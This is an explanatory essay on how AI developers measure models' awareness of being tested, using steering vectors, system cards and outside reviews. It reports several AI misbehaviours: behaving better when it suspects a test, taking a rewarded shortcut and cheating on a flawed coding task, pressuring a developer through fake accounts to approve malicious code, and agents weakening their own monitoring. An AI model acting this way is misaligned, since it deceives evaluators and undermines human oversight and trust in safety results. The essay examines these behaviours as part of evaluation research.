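Reading a model's internal representations can show that it may have recognised a test, but not how this affected its behaviour. To measure the effect, a developer can suppress the representation of being tested and rerun the test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary, the model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests. When Anthropic steered it away from recognising the tests, unsafe behaviour increased, and the rate of misaligned behaviour reached 8% in one trial.

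This result suggests that some of the good behaviour depended on the model's awareness of being tested. A test of the unedited model could not have provided this evidence. An off-target effect could also explain the increase, and developers can check for this by steering along unrelated directions.

The 8% figure comes from one steering vector in one trial, and customers receive the model without that edit, so it is not an estimate of how often the released model misbehaves. Steering is used here to measure the model, not to restrict it, though the results may lead a company to delay a release or train the model further.

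### Test awareness in the 2026 models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) reports how often the model showed awareness of being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same model with stricter safeguards, because anyone can use it. An investigator with tools for reading activations examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings linked test awareness to a specific choice the model made.

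| Model | Audit transcripts with a score of 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical post on LessWrong, points out that these figures don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The system card offers little or no estimate of either. The figures also depend on a judge's interpretation of the readings. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment was narrower, but it did involve changing the awareness and observing the result.

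Some outside evidence suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a separate programming task with flaws that a model could exploit.

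This experiment changed only the text given to the model, so anyone with an account could repeat it. The added sentence shows how a model behaves when told it is being tested, while suppressing a representation is meant to show how it behaves when it no longer treats the situation as a possible test. A developer needs the second kind of evidence to judge how far to trust a good test result.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows the problem too. Its system card, also from November 2026, reports more signs than before that the model detects when someone is evaluating it.

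During an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 put pressure on a real developer through fake accounts so that the developer would approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Repeating the evaluation with test awareness suppressed in the newer models would help settle this. If they still behaved well, that would support the training explanation. If they became as aggressive as Mythos 5, that would support the awareness explanation, provided that unrelated edits did not have the same effect.

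### Steering vectors in a product

Anthropic has also announced methods that include editing a model while customers use it. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with developing advanced AI systems without telling users when the limit applied. The system card passage quoted in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) lists three possible methods: changing the prompt, adding steering vectors, and fine-tuning a small number of weights. The passage doesn't show which Anthropic used, so it shows that the company considered steering ready for a product, but not that customers ever received steered answers.

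People who design chips or build systems for training models objected to the policy, saying that Anthropic was secretly making their work worse. Anthropic apologised two days after the release, according to *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (The News International, 2026). *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reported the same day that the company was reversing the policy.

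Anthropic treats skills that speed up AI development differently in later models. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), quoted by Breunig, the company took steps during training to hold back the skills that would do so most directly, such as writing faster low-level code for AI chips. In those areas, Fable 5.2 performs about as well as the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic adds that the training changes did not affect related skills, such as agentic coding and traditional machine-learning research, and that it does not alter those skills while the model is serving users. For a few topics, the product openly switches to a weaker model instead.

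The episode shows a practical disadvantage of internal interventions. Users know when a filter refuses a request, and can complain or go elsewhere, but if a steering vector makes an answer slightly worse, they can't tell this from an ordinary mistake. Suspicion continued after the policy ended, and in November 2026 some users claimed that Claude was silently sabotaging their machine-learning projects. Breunig found the claims unsubstantiated, since nobody had published full records or a repeatable experiment, and suggested that agents which make many unrequested changes can look like saboteurs. Asking the model doesn't help, because models tend to apologise even for good decisions.

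A company could tell users that an edit is active without describing it in detail. That would remove the main objection to the Fable 5 policy, but anyone trying to get around the edit would also know when it applies.

Even if Anthropic did use steering vectors, they limited the model's help with one subject, not its planning. A model that gives weaker help with training pipelines can still compare as many plans as before on every other task. Carlsmith's division would class this as a restriction on capabilities, and its purpose was to slow other people's AI development, not to contain the model's own aims. The later step of holding back skills in training has the same scope.

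The papers on the Claude and Gemini probes do not describe a planning limit either. The nearest thing in them is a budget that customers can set, to control cost, for the reasoning some models write out before they answer. When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a monitor, they set this budget to its minimum of 128 tokens, but the model often wrote considerably more. To use such a budget as a safety limit, a developer would have to enforce it more strictly, and it would still not limit any planning that happens in the activations.

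### How much assurance comes from limited capability

If released models have no known limit on their planning, their developers must have other reasons for thinking them safe enough to release. Anthropic makes its case at greatest length in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that the company's models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if severe and pervasive misalignment did exist.

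The company lists four measures for blocking harm: security for the model's weights, sandboxes (closed environments for running code), reviews of code changes, and classifiers. These control what the model can do and who can reach it. Activations may instead contribute to the case through the audits that look for misalignment before release, but the same document lists test awareness among its own limitations because it may be more common than the company believes.

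METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from the company's models was low as of July 2026. They reasoned mainly that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the public version leaves out, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

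The models' planning was in effect limited by what they had not yet learned rather than by anything an engineer had installed. Such a limit can disappear with the next training run, whereas a working designed limit would stay in place as the rest of the system improved. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

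Anthropic has become less confident too. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

As AI systems become more capable, more of the assurance that they are safe will have to come from safeguards. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, which is a reason not to rely on any one layer of protection.

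### What outsiders can check

Developers decide which tests to publish, and readers can't see the ones they left out. This is less of a concern when a result reflects badly on the developer. Anthropic, for example, has little commercial reason to invent the finding that its model behaved worse once steering had suppressed its awareness of being tested. But if a company reports that it found nothing wrong, the value of that statement depends on how hard it looked, which outsiders usually have to take on trust.

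Published reports are good evidence that something is possible or has happened, but much weaker evidence that something is rare. A product may use internal interventions that its system card doesn't mention. Before the Fable 5 system card, few users would have guessed that a company might use steering vectors on their answers.

Better access has not fully solved the problem. METR's October review was relatively brief and used only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have redacted it or vetoed its publication, but did neither. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw far more private data, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions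 about risk and say that redactions had affected the evidence behind them, so readers know the evidence exists but cannot assess it themselves.

Cotra (2026) raises a more basic difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that companies don't make standardised statements about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. They publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

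Internal interventions are harder for outsiders to check than filters. Anyone can send requests to a filtered model and count what gets through, as peralice did with the tempting task. Testing a steering vector requires running the model on the same inputs with and without the edit, which outsiders can't do without the developer's cooperation. The developer could keep the weights private and give an evaluator access to both versions, without revealing which is edited, so that the evaluator could measure what the edit changes.
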